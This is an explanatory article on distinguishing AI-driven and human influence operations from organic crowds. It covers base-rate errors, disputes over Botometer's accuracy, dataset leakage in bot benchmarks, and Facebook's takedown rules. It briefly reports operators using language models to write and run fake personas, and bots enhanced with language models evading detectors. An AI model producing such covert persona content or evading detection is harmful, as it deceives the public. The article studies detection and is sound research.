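# Telling AI-driven influence operations apart from human campaigns and spontaneous online crowds

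## What has to be told apart, and why rare things are easily misjudged

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, it usually involves many accounts pushing one message, often through personas, which are invented identities presented as real people. The person or organisation running the operation is its operator, who may work for a paying client. Since late 2022, operators have had cheap access to language models, programs that write fluent text on request. Operators can also let these programs control when an account posts and whom it answers.

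Platforms, researchers, journalists, AI companies and governments all look for these operations and try to attribute them. An attribution is a reasoned claim about who or what produced an activity, with a stated degree of confidence. Platforms often follow it with a takedown, in which they remove a network of accounts for breaking their rules on deception. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, counted more than 350 takedowns by the three largest platforms between 2018 and mid-2022.

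Influence operations are hard to identify because honest people also say the same thing at the same time. A false positive, meaning a genuine account or crowd wrongly labeled a bot or an operation, can cause real people to lose their accounts and their credibility. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) also warned that wrongly blaming a foreign state could lead policymakers to impose sanctions "under mistaken pretenses", and that a false accusation before an election could shift the debate or damage trust in the result.

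### Three explanations for one surge

Suppose 4,000 accounts complain about a planned dam in one evening, many in nearly the same words. Software may be running the accounts. People may be posting under direction, as employees, hired posters or party volunteers with a script. Or the accounts may belong to a spontaneous crowd, people who act alike without a director because they read the same news, hold the same beliefs, copy each other or see what the platform's ranking algorithm shows them. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), a study of how posts spread through networks, calls this "organic synchronization".

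An account whose posting is automated is called a bot, but so is a web crawler, a program that visits websites to index them for search engines and does not post on social media. People confused the two in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Automated traffic from Yandex's network fell almost to zero in a chart from Cloudflare, a firm that handles traffic for millions of websites, and many people concluded that Russian propaganda bots had gone quiet. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it felt easier to breathe on social media. But most of the bots in the chart were web crawlers, as Facciani (2026) explained in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, drawing on the researcher Renée DiResta. The network-analysis company Graphika examined the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and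 Influence Operations* (2026) and found no notable decline.

Real campaigns seldom fit one explanation. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, studied three and found a different mix of directed work, cultivated supporters and self-organising crowds in each. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran the most tightly controlled of the three, with supervisors giving staff lists of topics for their shifts. The agency had more than 3,000 Twitter accounts, some posing as Black Lives Matter activists and others as white conservatives from the American South. Its first tweets about Black Lives Matter came about 18 months after the movement began, so Russian operators took part in the conversation but did not create the movement.

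In the campaign against the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers in rebel-held Syria, Russian state media produced and amplified accusations, but most of the core Twitter accounts that spread them seemed to belong to sincere activists. Starbird and colleagues suspected that foreign agents ran a few prominent accounts, but found it very difficult to tell these from the activists' accounts. In their third case, conspiracy theories about mass shootings, a community of believers started theorizing again after each shooting without being prompted. Russian and Iranian outlets then helped keep the theories going.

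People who expect bots can also overlook a government's real supporters. Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, examined 1,388 pro-regime accounts behind popular Persian tweets during the 2022 protests in Iran that followed Mahsa Amini's death in police custody. They judged 84% of the accounts to be probably not coordinated and classed 18% as suspicious. Their sample favours that result because it contains only tweets with more than 1,000 likes in a day, which leaves out bots that attract few likes. The coders also worked from public profiles and posts, so they could easily have mistaken a paid supporter writing under his own name for a volunteer.

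These mixtures now include AI, but it has not replaced the people in them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local machines. Much of this description comes from status reports that one user asked ChatGPT to polish, and OpenAI could match only some of the reports' claims to online activity.

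### Four questions that people run together

Investigators have to answer four separate questions: whether an account is automated, whether a machine wrote the text, whether the accounts are coordinated, and who directs them. Answering one does not answer the others, as a few invented cases show.

A river authority's account that posts the water level every hour from a sensor is a bot, but it deceives nobody. A nurse in Porto asks a chatbot to turn her notes on hospital pay into good English, then posts the result from her own account. The chatbot wrote the text, but a person with a real grievance decided to post it. A script makes 200 fake accounts repeat a politician's old speeches. Those accounts are fully automated, but none of their text is machine-written.

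An AI-driven account is one whose text, or whose choice of when and how to act, comes from a language model. The nurse's account counts as AI-driven whenever she pastes in the chatbot's text, so the label alone implies neither automation nor deceit. Investigators once had an easier rule. A guide from about 2018 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council said that an account which writes individual posts "cannot be classified as a bot". The guide, republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network as *How to Identify Bots, Trolls, and Botnets*, also treated bots and trolls (people who provoke others online) as mutually exclusive. That was reasonable when most bots could only copy, but a language model can write a different post for every account.

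Accounts are coordinated when their behaviour is more alike than independent action would explain. Coordination need not be deceptive or automated: members of a singer's fan club who agree to post one hashtag at eight o'clock are coordinated, but they are human and honest, while a man with a single fake account is deceptive without being coordinated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties, and also separates automation from coordination. It cites earlier studies in which coordinated and automated accounts overlapped weakly or showed no correlation.

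Actual groups can be hard to classify. The Patriotic Journalist Network, a group of American conservatives on Twitter, coordinated with shared tools and some automation to spread its messages, and its members advertised their membership by putting its hashtag in their profiles. Platforms' rules have a category narrower than coordination, called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are.

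It is harder than any of this to establish who directs the accounts. Suppose twelve accounts praise a mayor from the same office computers. The shared machines are strong evidence of coordination, but the accounts might be run by the mayor's party, a marketing firm working for a client, or an opponent hoping the mayor gets blamed. OpenAI's August 2026 report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes a real case. ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia had written posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the institute or to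 the users in Russia.

### Who can see what

Each of the four questions calls for different evidence, and no single party normally holds all of it.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and journalists | Public posts, their timing, links between accounts, website registrations | Logins, devices, posts that a platform has already removed |
| Platforms | All of that for their own service, plus logins, devices and earlier takedowns | Activity on other services, prompts, contracts and payments |
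| AI companies | Their own users' prompts, the resulting text and account details | Work done with other models, and the route from the text to the posting account |
| States and courts | Seized servers and domains, company records under warrant, secret intelligence | Evidence beyond their legal or intelligence reach, and often the freedom to publish what they know |

Public posts can reveal similarity, and sometimes much more, but they rarely identify an operator. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations from 24 organisations. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution and four made none. They concluded that most public attributions are inherited. A platform reaches a finding from private data, and outsiders then look for public evidence to support it. Several reports that name the same culprit may therefore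 rest on one body of evidence that none of their writers has seen. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) note in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* that platforms have since restricted researchers' data connections further, in 2024 and 2025.

An AI company can sometimes see a link between social media accounts that outsiders can't. In one Russian case, OpenAI saw a user generate seven tweets with a single prompt, then found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. To someone reading X, these would have looked like six people with similar opinions. OpenAI still could not establish how the tweets got from its user to those accounts. Such findings appear in threat reports, which AI companies publish about misuse by their own users.

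Courts can compel the disclosure of evidence that others have to infer. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts. The operators had used the domains to register the accounts on X, according to the warrants, as reported in CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* (2024). The Justice Department said that the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the network and that Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. This attribution is far more specific than "Russian bots", but it is the government's own account of the evidence.

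Attributions differ in how much they establish. Smith and colleagues distinguish between finding that the actors were in a certain country and connecting them with an organisation there. Showing that the organisation acted for the government takes further evidence, such as a procurement contract, and the most complete attribution also identifies the individuals who did the work. A reader who takes "accounts based in Russia" to mean "the Russian government" draws a conclusion that the investigators may have deliberately avoided.

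### The arithmetic of rare things

Even a good test makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. The base rate, written p, is the share of accounts that are bots before anyone applies a test. Let s be the share of bots that the test catches, and f the share of humans that it wrongly flags. Among N accounts there are N·p bots, and the test correctly flags N·s·p of them. It also flags N·f·(1 − p) humans. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes N:

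share of flagged accounts that are truly bots = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Take 100,000 accounts and a test that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans.

| Base rate p | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | about 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | about 49% |
| 15% | 13,500 | 4,250 | about 76% |

The test is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1%, it correctly flags 900 bots but also wrongly flags 4,950 humans, which is 5% of the 99,000 humans tested. For nine flags in ten to be right at that base rate, the test could wrongly flag only about one human in a thousand.

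The number of flagged accounts is also a poor estimate of the number of bots. At a base rate of 1%, the test flags 5,850 accounts, almost 6% of the total. Even a test that is right about 90% of bots and 90% of humans flags a tenth of a population that contains no bots. High accuracy therefore does not make prevalence estimates reliable, although *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of published estimates, infers that they are reliable from accuracies typically above 80% and often above 90%. One model in the survey classed 18,324 of 99,378 users as bots in the discussion of MacronLeaks, a leak from Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. That is 18%, close to what the test in the table would flag if 15% of users were bots. A test that wrongly flagged 18% of humans would give the same figure if there were no bots.

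Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call this way of measuring prevalence circular. A classifier needs an assumption about p to decide where to draw the line between bot and human, but p is what the researcher wants to measure. One score from Botometer, a widely used rating tool, assumed a base rate of 15%, which came from an earlier version of the tool. Varol and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, had estimated that up to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. They cautioned that such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a bot, and thought 15% might be too low because sophisticated bots can fool the people who label the examples.

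In principle, if s and f are known, the true share can be calculated as p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f). When 5.85% are flagged, this gives the true 1%. But a researcher who believed f was 4% would get 2.2%, and one who believed it was 5.5% would get 0.4%. The calculation requires the error rate among the people actually under study, and a rate measured on office workers may not hold for activists who post all night.

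People also judge from an assumed base rate, which is often too high. They tend to overestimate how common bots are and to mistake opponents for bots, according to Indiana University research that the Ukrainian outlet Texty described in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026). The same arithmetic applies to whole episodes, where p is the share of all surges that are operations. This share is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a list of the innocent surges.

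A second, independent test makes flags much more reliable. If another test with the same error rates is applied to the 5,850 flagged accounts, about 810 bots and 248 humans remain flagged, and the share of correct flags rises from 15% to 77%. Tests based on login records and writing style may be close to independent. But if both tests rely on posting through the night, the second will mostly flag the same humans who stay up late again.

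## Scoring single accounts for automation, and the dispute over its errors

The tests in those calculations had known error rates, but the error rates of real bot detectors are much harder to measure. Researchers argued for years about the errors of Botometer, the most popular detector.

Early detectors were rules of thumb. A rule from the Oxford Internet Institute treated 50 tweets a day as a sign of automation. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023), a survey of detection methods, describes other rules that flagged new accounts, repetitive posts, or accounts that followed far more people than followed them. These rules caught enthusiastic people as well as bots, and a bot's owner could evade them by slowing the bot down. During the 2010s most researchers moved to supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples already labeled "bot" or "human".

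### How Botometer scored an account

A group at Indiana University released the tool in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It had handled more than a million requests by early 2016 (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). Six years later it was handling about a quarter of a million a day, according to *Botometer 101*, a tutorial by three of its developers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022).

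Version 4, released in 2020, was trained on 14 collections with 37,575 accounts labeled as bots and 26,442 labeled as humans. Researchers had labeled some accounts by eye. Other bots were fake followers that researchers had bought, or accounts that declared themselves to be bots. Almost half of the bots came from a single collection of spam accounts that posted links to pornographic sites, and more than a fifth of the humans were celebrities.

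To score a new account, Botometer downloaded the account's 200 latest tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned it. It then turned these data into more than 1,000 numbers, called features, of six types. The examples below come from the tutorial, Gallwitz and Kreil, and a later chapter in *Social Bots* by Botometer's developers, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024).

| Type of feature | Examples |
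|---|---|
| User profile | Length of the screen name, age of the account, use of the default picture |
| Friends | Median number of followers among the account's contacts |
| Network | Statistics on who retweets whom |
| Timing | Tweets per day, variation in the gaps between tweets |
| Content and language | Numbers of verbs, nouns and adjectives |
| Sentiment | Average happiness of the words used |

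A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, turned the features into a score. Each tree is a short series of yes/no questions, such as whether the account is less than a month old and whether it follows ten times as many people as follow it. During training, the computer picks the questions that best separate the labeled bots from the labeled humans. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random part of the data. If 70 out of 100 trees classify an account as a bot, its score is 0.7.

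Version 4 replaced the single forest with several, one for humans and one for each type of bot, because different bots have different giveaways. For instance, fake followers follow an unusually large number of accounts, and old-fashioned spam bots use a lot of adjectives.

The developers reported accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The early versions reached 0.90 to 0.94, and version 4 reached 0.99. In each case, they trained the tool on part of the labeled collections and tested it on the rest, so the test accounts came from the same sources as the training accounts.

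Many users read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the account was a bot. It only meant that the account was more bot-like than one with a score of 0.3. From version 3, the website therefore showed scores on a scale from 0 to 5, and the developers added a real probability, the Complete Automation Probability or CAP. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | S) = p · P(S | bot) / [p · P(S | bot) + (1 − p) · P(S | human)]

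Here S is the score, P(S | bot) and P(S | human) describe how common that score is among labeled bots and labeled humans, and p is the base rate of bots, which the developers set at 15%. Suppose a score is ten times as common among bots as among humans. The probability that an account with that score is a bot is 91% if p is 50%, 64% if p is 15%, and 9% if p is 1%. Gallwitz and Kreil say Botometer's ordinary score assumed a base rate of roughly 50%.

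Even the tutorial uses the term "false positive rate" loosely. In its example, 10% of the accounts that score above 0.96 are human, which it calls a false positive rate of 10%. The term normally means the share of all human accounts that are flagged, which could be well under 1% here.

### A count of bots depends on the threshold

To count bots, researchers had to choose a score threshold and treat every account above it as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) noted in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* that these thresholds varied widely. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used 0.43 and estimated that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Keller and Klinger used 0.76, and another group used a complete automation probability (CAP) of 0.25.

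The developers' tutorial shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, SHIB and FLOKI, and 2,000 about Apple's shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7, the order reversed, because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

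For this reason, the developers advised against fixed thresholds and recommended either comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups or labeling some accounts by hand to find a threshold that suits the data. When Elon Musk's team used Botometer in 2022 to argue that 33% of Twitter's "visible accounts" were false or spam, Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

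This advice had limited effect. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a December 2022 study of bots in the COVID-19 discussion, mentions that Botometer's scores are imprecise but still counts every account above a threshold as a social bot. The tutorial calls 0.5 the most common threshold in the literature, and one of its examples is a 2018 study by several of Botometer's own developers, who also tried other values. The makers of a rival tool, BotHunter, did recommend a fixed threshold of 0.70 in *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2021).

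### Known humans and known bots

Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on people whose identity was not in doubt. In April 2018, at a threshold of 0.5, it classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. In May 2019 the figure was only 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suggested that the developers might have added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. By then Botometer was on version 3, whose training data included almost 6,000 celebrity accounts that earlier versions had lacked. This is consistent with the suggestion but does not establish that the added accounts included members of Congress.

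Other groups fared worse in the same month, and Botometer also missed many real bots.

| Accounts tested in May 2019 | Share misclassified |
|---|---|
| NASA-related accounts | 10.5% classed as bots |
| Nobel laureates | 12% classed as bots |
| Female directors | 14% classed as bots |
| Reuters journalists | 17.7% classed as bots |
| UN Women staff | 21.9% classed as bots |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | 35.9% classed as bots |
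| Bots listed by *New Scientist* | 36% classed as humans |
| Bots listed by Botwiki, a catalogue of bots | 60.7% classed as humans |

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested this more systematically by requesting scores every day from March to June 2019 for a set of accounts that eventually numbered 4,134: members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament, self-declared bots in English and German, and accounts the developers had used for training. Across all of these, the AUC was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 the developers had published.

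Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found an AUC of 0.93 when they compared the mostly English-language bots with US politicians, but only 0.77 when they compared the same bots with German politicians. Since only the humans differed, the German politicians must have received more bot-like scores. If version 3 had simply become better at recognising politicians, it should have done better on the Germans too. Perhaps Botometer had learned the specific American accounts, as Gallwitz and Kreil suspected, or perhaps it worked better on accounts from the English-speaking world.

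Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, the developers' own estimate for Twitter. At a threshold of 0.76, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 90% of the bots. The tool had flagged only 27 of the 516 politicians, or about 5%, but false flags still outnumbered correct ones because only 15% of the accounts were bots and the high threshold caught few of them.

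Scores also changed from day to day, because they depended on an account's latest tweets. Over the three months, 27% of the English-language bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. A researcher who scored every account twice, a week apart, would have got two somewhat different lists of bots.

### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

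Politicians and Nobel laureates are unusual users, so these tests are weak evidence of how often Botometer was wrong in an ordinary study. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore individually examined accounts that it had flagged in real research settings.

Gallwitz and Kreil began by repeating Keller and Klinger's study of the Twitter followers of seven German parties around the 2017 federal election, which had reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the campaign. They downloaded the followers again in May 2019, found 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once, and applied the same threshold of 0.76. This time 270,572 accounts, or 51.8%, scored above it. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the share was 67%.

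The number of bots is very unlikely to have multiplied like this while the parties' total following shrank. But Botometer had moved to a new version, and according to the developers' tutorial, scores from different versions are usually not comparable. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about the followers in 2017, but it does undermine borrowing a threshold from an earlier study.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109. They read the tweets and replies, looked for unusual timing, and checked which apps had sent the posts. They judged that none of the 109 was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman whose only tweet, in 2017, asked Microsoft for help with her account. Many others had been silent for months or years. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave any new account a score close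 to the maximum after its first tweet.

They concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the parties' followers was zero. A sample of 109 is too small to support so exact a figure. Even with no bots in the sample, bots could, at 95% confidence, make up as much as 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300. That is still a small fraction of the roughly 83,000 that the original 9.9% implied.

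Their other check avoided the problem of silent accounts. Adam Dunn and colleagues had studied US Twitter users' exposure to posts about vaccines, using Botometer to score about 5.1 million accounts that had posted on the subject. Of these, 197,971 scored above 0.5. Dunn's group had concluded that bots played a limited role, and they shared their list. Gallwitz and Kreil drew 132 accounts from it, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, 116 showed no sign of automation. They included a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York, a former director at the World Health Organization, and at least two people who were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal containing the word "vaccinations", which sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

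The other five used some automation. One was a feed of Dutch research jobs, and another was a hospital doctor who scheduled tweets through a commercial service and had gained 11 followers in a year. None of the five spread criticism of vaccines. Twitter may have removed the 11 deleted accounts for being bots, but even if all of them were bots, 88% of the flags in the sample would still be wrong.

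Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies by other researchers who had checked Botometer's results before relying on them.

| Discussion | Flagged accounts checked | Accounts with some automation |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Mask-wearing during COVID-19 | 29 | 0 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

The mask study is small but has the best design of the four. Its researchers labeled a random sample of 500 users, including those Botometer had not flagged, and found no bots. Botometer had flagged 29 of the 500, so it mistook 5.8% of the humans in this sample for bots.

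Gallwitz and Kreil's argument that such counts are circular starts from the rule that an ideal classifier follows. Given an account's features x, it should answer "bot" only if

p · P(x | bot) > (1 − p) · P(x | human)

Lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising p. A researcher who expects many bots will pick a lower threshold, and so find more bots, than one who expects few. The choice matters because the scores of bots and humans overlap widely.

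### What the training accounts had in common

Botometer did so well on its labeled accounts and so badly elsewhere that there is some reason to doubt the labels. In 2019 the largest group of "bots" in the training data was a collection of spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected them had called them "content polluters" and, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, had not claimed they were automated. Botometer's developers left this collection out of version 4.

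Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found a more general problem when they tried to separate bots from humans in widely used datasets using decision trees of at most four questions in a row. On Cresci-2017, where the best neural network was almost perfect, they classified 98% of the accounts correctly just by checking whether each had used the word "earthquake".

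The reason was how researchers had put the collection together. The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, which sent an automated reply to people who tweeted about an earthquake, asking for more information. The bots came from other sources, including a spam campaign for a candidate in a mayoral election in Rome. A program trained on these accounts can score very well by learning to recognize where each group came from, without learning anything about automation.

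On another collection, TwiBot-20, Hays and colleagues classified 82% of accounts correctly by checking only whether Twitter had verified them. The best detector at the time got 87% right. The researchers who built TwiBot-20 had started from well-known verified users and automatically labeled every verified account as human, so verification status revealed many of the labels. Computer scientists call it leakage when information from the labeling process reaches a detector and inflates its test results.

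A detector that relies on such clues should fail on accounts that someone else collected. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of ten collections and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of bots and of humans classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. It was between 52% and 57% on six of the ten collections, and between 77% and 84% on three that shared accounts with the training data or came from the same researchers. In a related test, their forests used only basic counts such as followers and tweets, and richer features might transfer better. But Yang, Varol and colleagues also describe weak transfer between collections in the developers' own experiments, where some results were worse than chance.

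### Which objections survive

Several developers and allied researchers answered the critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that social media teams often run public figures' accounts, so these accounts do not represent ordinary users, and that anyone can make a detector look bad by choosing the right test accounts. This is a fair answer to the 47% figure for Congress, which does not measure Botometer's general accuracy.

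In tests on known humans, the tool misjudged 0.4% of one group and 35.9% of another in the same month. A researcher therefore cannot use one group's error rate to correct a count in another. The complaint about hand-picked accounts does not apply to the checks of flagged accounts, because Gallwitz and Kreil selected those accounts at fixed intervals from complete lists.

Cresci and colleagues also objected to how Gallwitz and Kreil labeled accounts. Botometer's developers count an account as a bot if it is partly automated, while Gallwitz and Kreil looked for accounts that pretend to be human to manipulate opinion. Their definition excludes a news agency's automatic feed of headlines. Cresci and colleagues argued that a test should use the same definition as the tool it evaluates, and that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their criteria within a single study.

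The objection is sound, but it barely changes the results of the hand checks. By the developers' definition, five of the 121 vaccine accounts were bots. In the German sample, Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts that may have scored high because they posted through another service or a mobile game. Even if all eight count as bots, 101 of the 109 flags were wrong.

When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser published their results, the developers likewise suggested that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one possible case, a woman whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

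The developers could also say that they had kept improving the tool. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledged that version 4 performed better overall and addressed some of their criticisms. But each retraining corrected known mistakes by using the accounts that had exposed them, so nobody could then use those accounts to check whether the tool had become better at recognising people it had never seen. The training data for version 4 included the politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's own study.

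The developers had given sensible warnings about thresholds, but many users ignored them. The developers preferred comparing distributions of scores instead, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups with the same share of bots could have quite different distributions, so a higher average does not necessarily mean more bots.

The circularity argument applies to anyone who counts flagged accounts without checking them. Researchers can still measure prevalence if they label a random sample from the discussion they are studying and use the error rates in that sample to correct the count. The researchers in the mask study did this labeling and decided to ignore Botometer's results.

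Hays and colleagues used tiny decision trees, each fitted to one collection of accounts, to show that a high score on these collections proves little. Cresci and colleagues called it unfair to compare general-purpose detectors with such trees, but Hays and colleagues had not proposed the trees as detectors. Cresci and colleagues themselves warn that detectors can exploit the way accounts were collected.

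The critics' broadest claims went too far. Gallwitz and Kreil called the whole field "fundamentally flawed" and wrote that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. But they had examined only one tool, and they had not looked at the accounts it rated as human, where a well-disguised bot would be. Cresci and colleagues correctly replied that other methods examine groups of accounts rather than scoring each one alone. Two years after Gallwitz and Kreil's paper, the US Justice Department described the network of 968 accounts it attributed to Russia.

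Studies that counted accounts above a Botometer threshold without checking them still have a serious problem, because people who did check found that nearly all of the flags were wrong. The checks cover only four discussions, and the researchers who carried out the two largest were already sceptical and knew that Botometer had flagged every account they were judging. Even so, they found such a large share of the flags to be wrong that a few misjudged accounts would not change the conclusion.

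### Account scoring in 2025 and 2026

Botometer stopped working on current accounts in 2023, after Musk bought Twitter and the company ended free access to its data. It can now score only historical data, according to the review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) draws on old logs of the queries that people sent to Botometer.

The developers' 2017 estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots is still cited. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) uses it to explain why Twitter is worth studying. Since the estimate was published, Twitter has changed its owner, its rules and probably many of its users.

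Researchers have continued to build detectors, mostly for the same older accounts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces the test collections from Cresci-2017 through TwiBot-20 to TwiBot-22, which contains about a million accounts. *CSC* (September 2026), a detector paper, still uses the two TwiBot collections. It also includes a small check on newer accounts driven by language models, but these come from Reddit and do not fit the Twitter data's format.

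Results vary widely between these collections. *BotUmc* (2025) reports F1 scores for a graph attention network, a common type of neural network that learns from the links between accounts. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bots that the detector catches, and has a maximum of 100.

| Collection | Bots in the collection | F1 of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
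| Cresci-2015 | 63% | 97.2 | 96.4% |
| TwiBot-20 | 56% | 80.5 | 77.3% |
| TwiBot-22 | 14% | 53.5 | 77.5% |

Part of the fall in F1 may reflect the lower base rate. This network's 77.3% accuracy on TwiBot-20 is more revealing, because Hays and colleagues had done better by checking only whether the account was verified.

The labels in TwiBot-22 are another weakness. The dataset's makers could not label a million accounts by hand, so they combined eight hand-written labeling rules with the output of seven existing classifiers, as *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* explains. The resulting labels were 10.5% more accurate than those of TwiBot-20. But a new detector that scores well on TwiBot-22 has partly learned to reproduce the output of older detectors, including their mistakes, and a better detector could score lower because it avoids those mistakes.

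*CSC* also reports calibration, which is how closely a detector's stated probabilities match the outcomes. When a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the accounts it gives a 70% probability of being bots are bots. Botometer's early scores lacked this property. Good calibration on a test collection depends on that collection's labels and share of bots, which may not hold on a live platform.

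Some researchers have begun to test detectors on kinds of accounts that were not in the training data, which is closer to what an investigator faces with a new campaign. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, trained detectors on three collections from 2011 to 2020 and then applied them, without retraining, to bots that adapt their behaviour in an experiment. Published figures differ widely with the setting. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, cite detection accuracy above 98% in some controlled tests and evasion rates of up to 29.6% for bots enhanced with language models in others.

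Yang, Varol and colleagues recommend that researchers who want accurate results label some accounts from the discussion they are studying as bot or human, then train a detector on those accounts. This has become harder for outsiders since X ended free access to its data. X still has the posts, along with login and device records that were never available to Botometer.

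## Platform takedowns and the naming of operators, from 2017

People ran most of the accounts in the best-known influence operation of those years. Around the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency posted as invented Americans. Tools that detect automation, such as Botometer, are little help in finding such accounts because a person types each post.

Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017), of Facebook's security staff, reported in *Information Operations and Facebook* that coordinated people, rather than automated processes, produced most of the false amplification in influence operations on the site. They had seen this pattern in several countries. Running the accounts often took language skills and a basic knowledge of the target country's politics. Less skilled posters sometimes worked from outlines, which could make their posts look automated.

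Later in 2017 Facebook attributed much of the abuse around the election to the agency. It had linked many seemingly unrelated accounts partly through quirks in how the agency's staff behaved (Facebook, 2018). The company now needed a rule that covered people using fake identities as well as bots.

### A rule against deception

Facebook first removed accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour in September 2017, according to the timeline in its *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Elections* (2020). Gleicher, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the reasoning in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019). Most posts in these campaigns are not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters wrote them. Facebook therefore acted on deceptive behaviour, regardless of who was responsible or what they posted. Such a rule allows a fan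 club to agree on a hashtag but prohibits an office from posting it through thirty personas.

The identity of the people behind a network still affected how much Facebook removed. In 2019 it distinguished three categories.

| Category | What it covered | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Non-government campaigns in their own country that relied on fake accounts | Removed all accounts, Pages and groups directly involved, including authentic ones |
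| Foreign or government interference | The same behaviour by a foreign actor or for a government | Also removed everything else that the people and organisations behind it had on the platform |
| Other inauthentic behaviour | Spam and fake engagement that did not mainly rely on fake accounts | Restricted, warned, ranked lower or removed the accounts |

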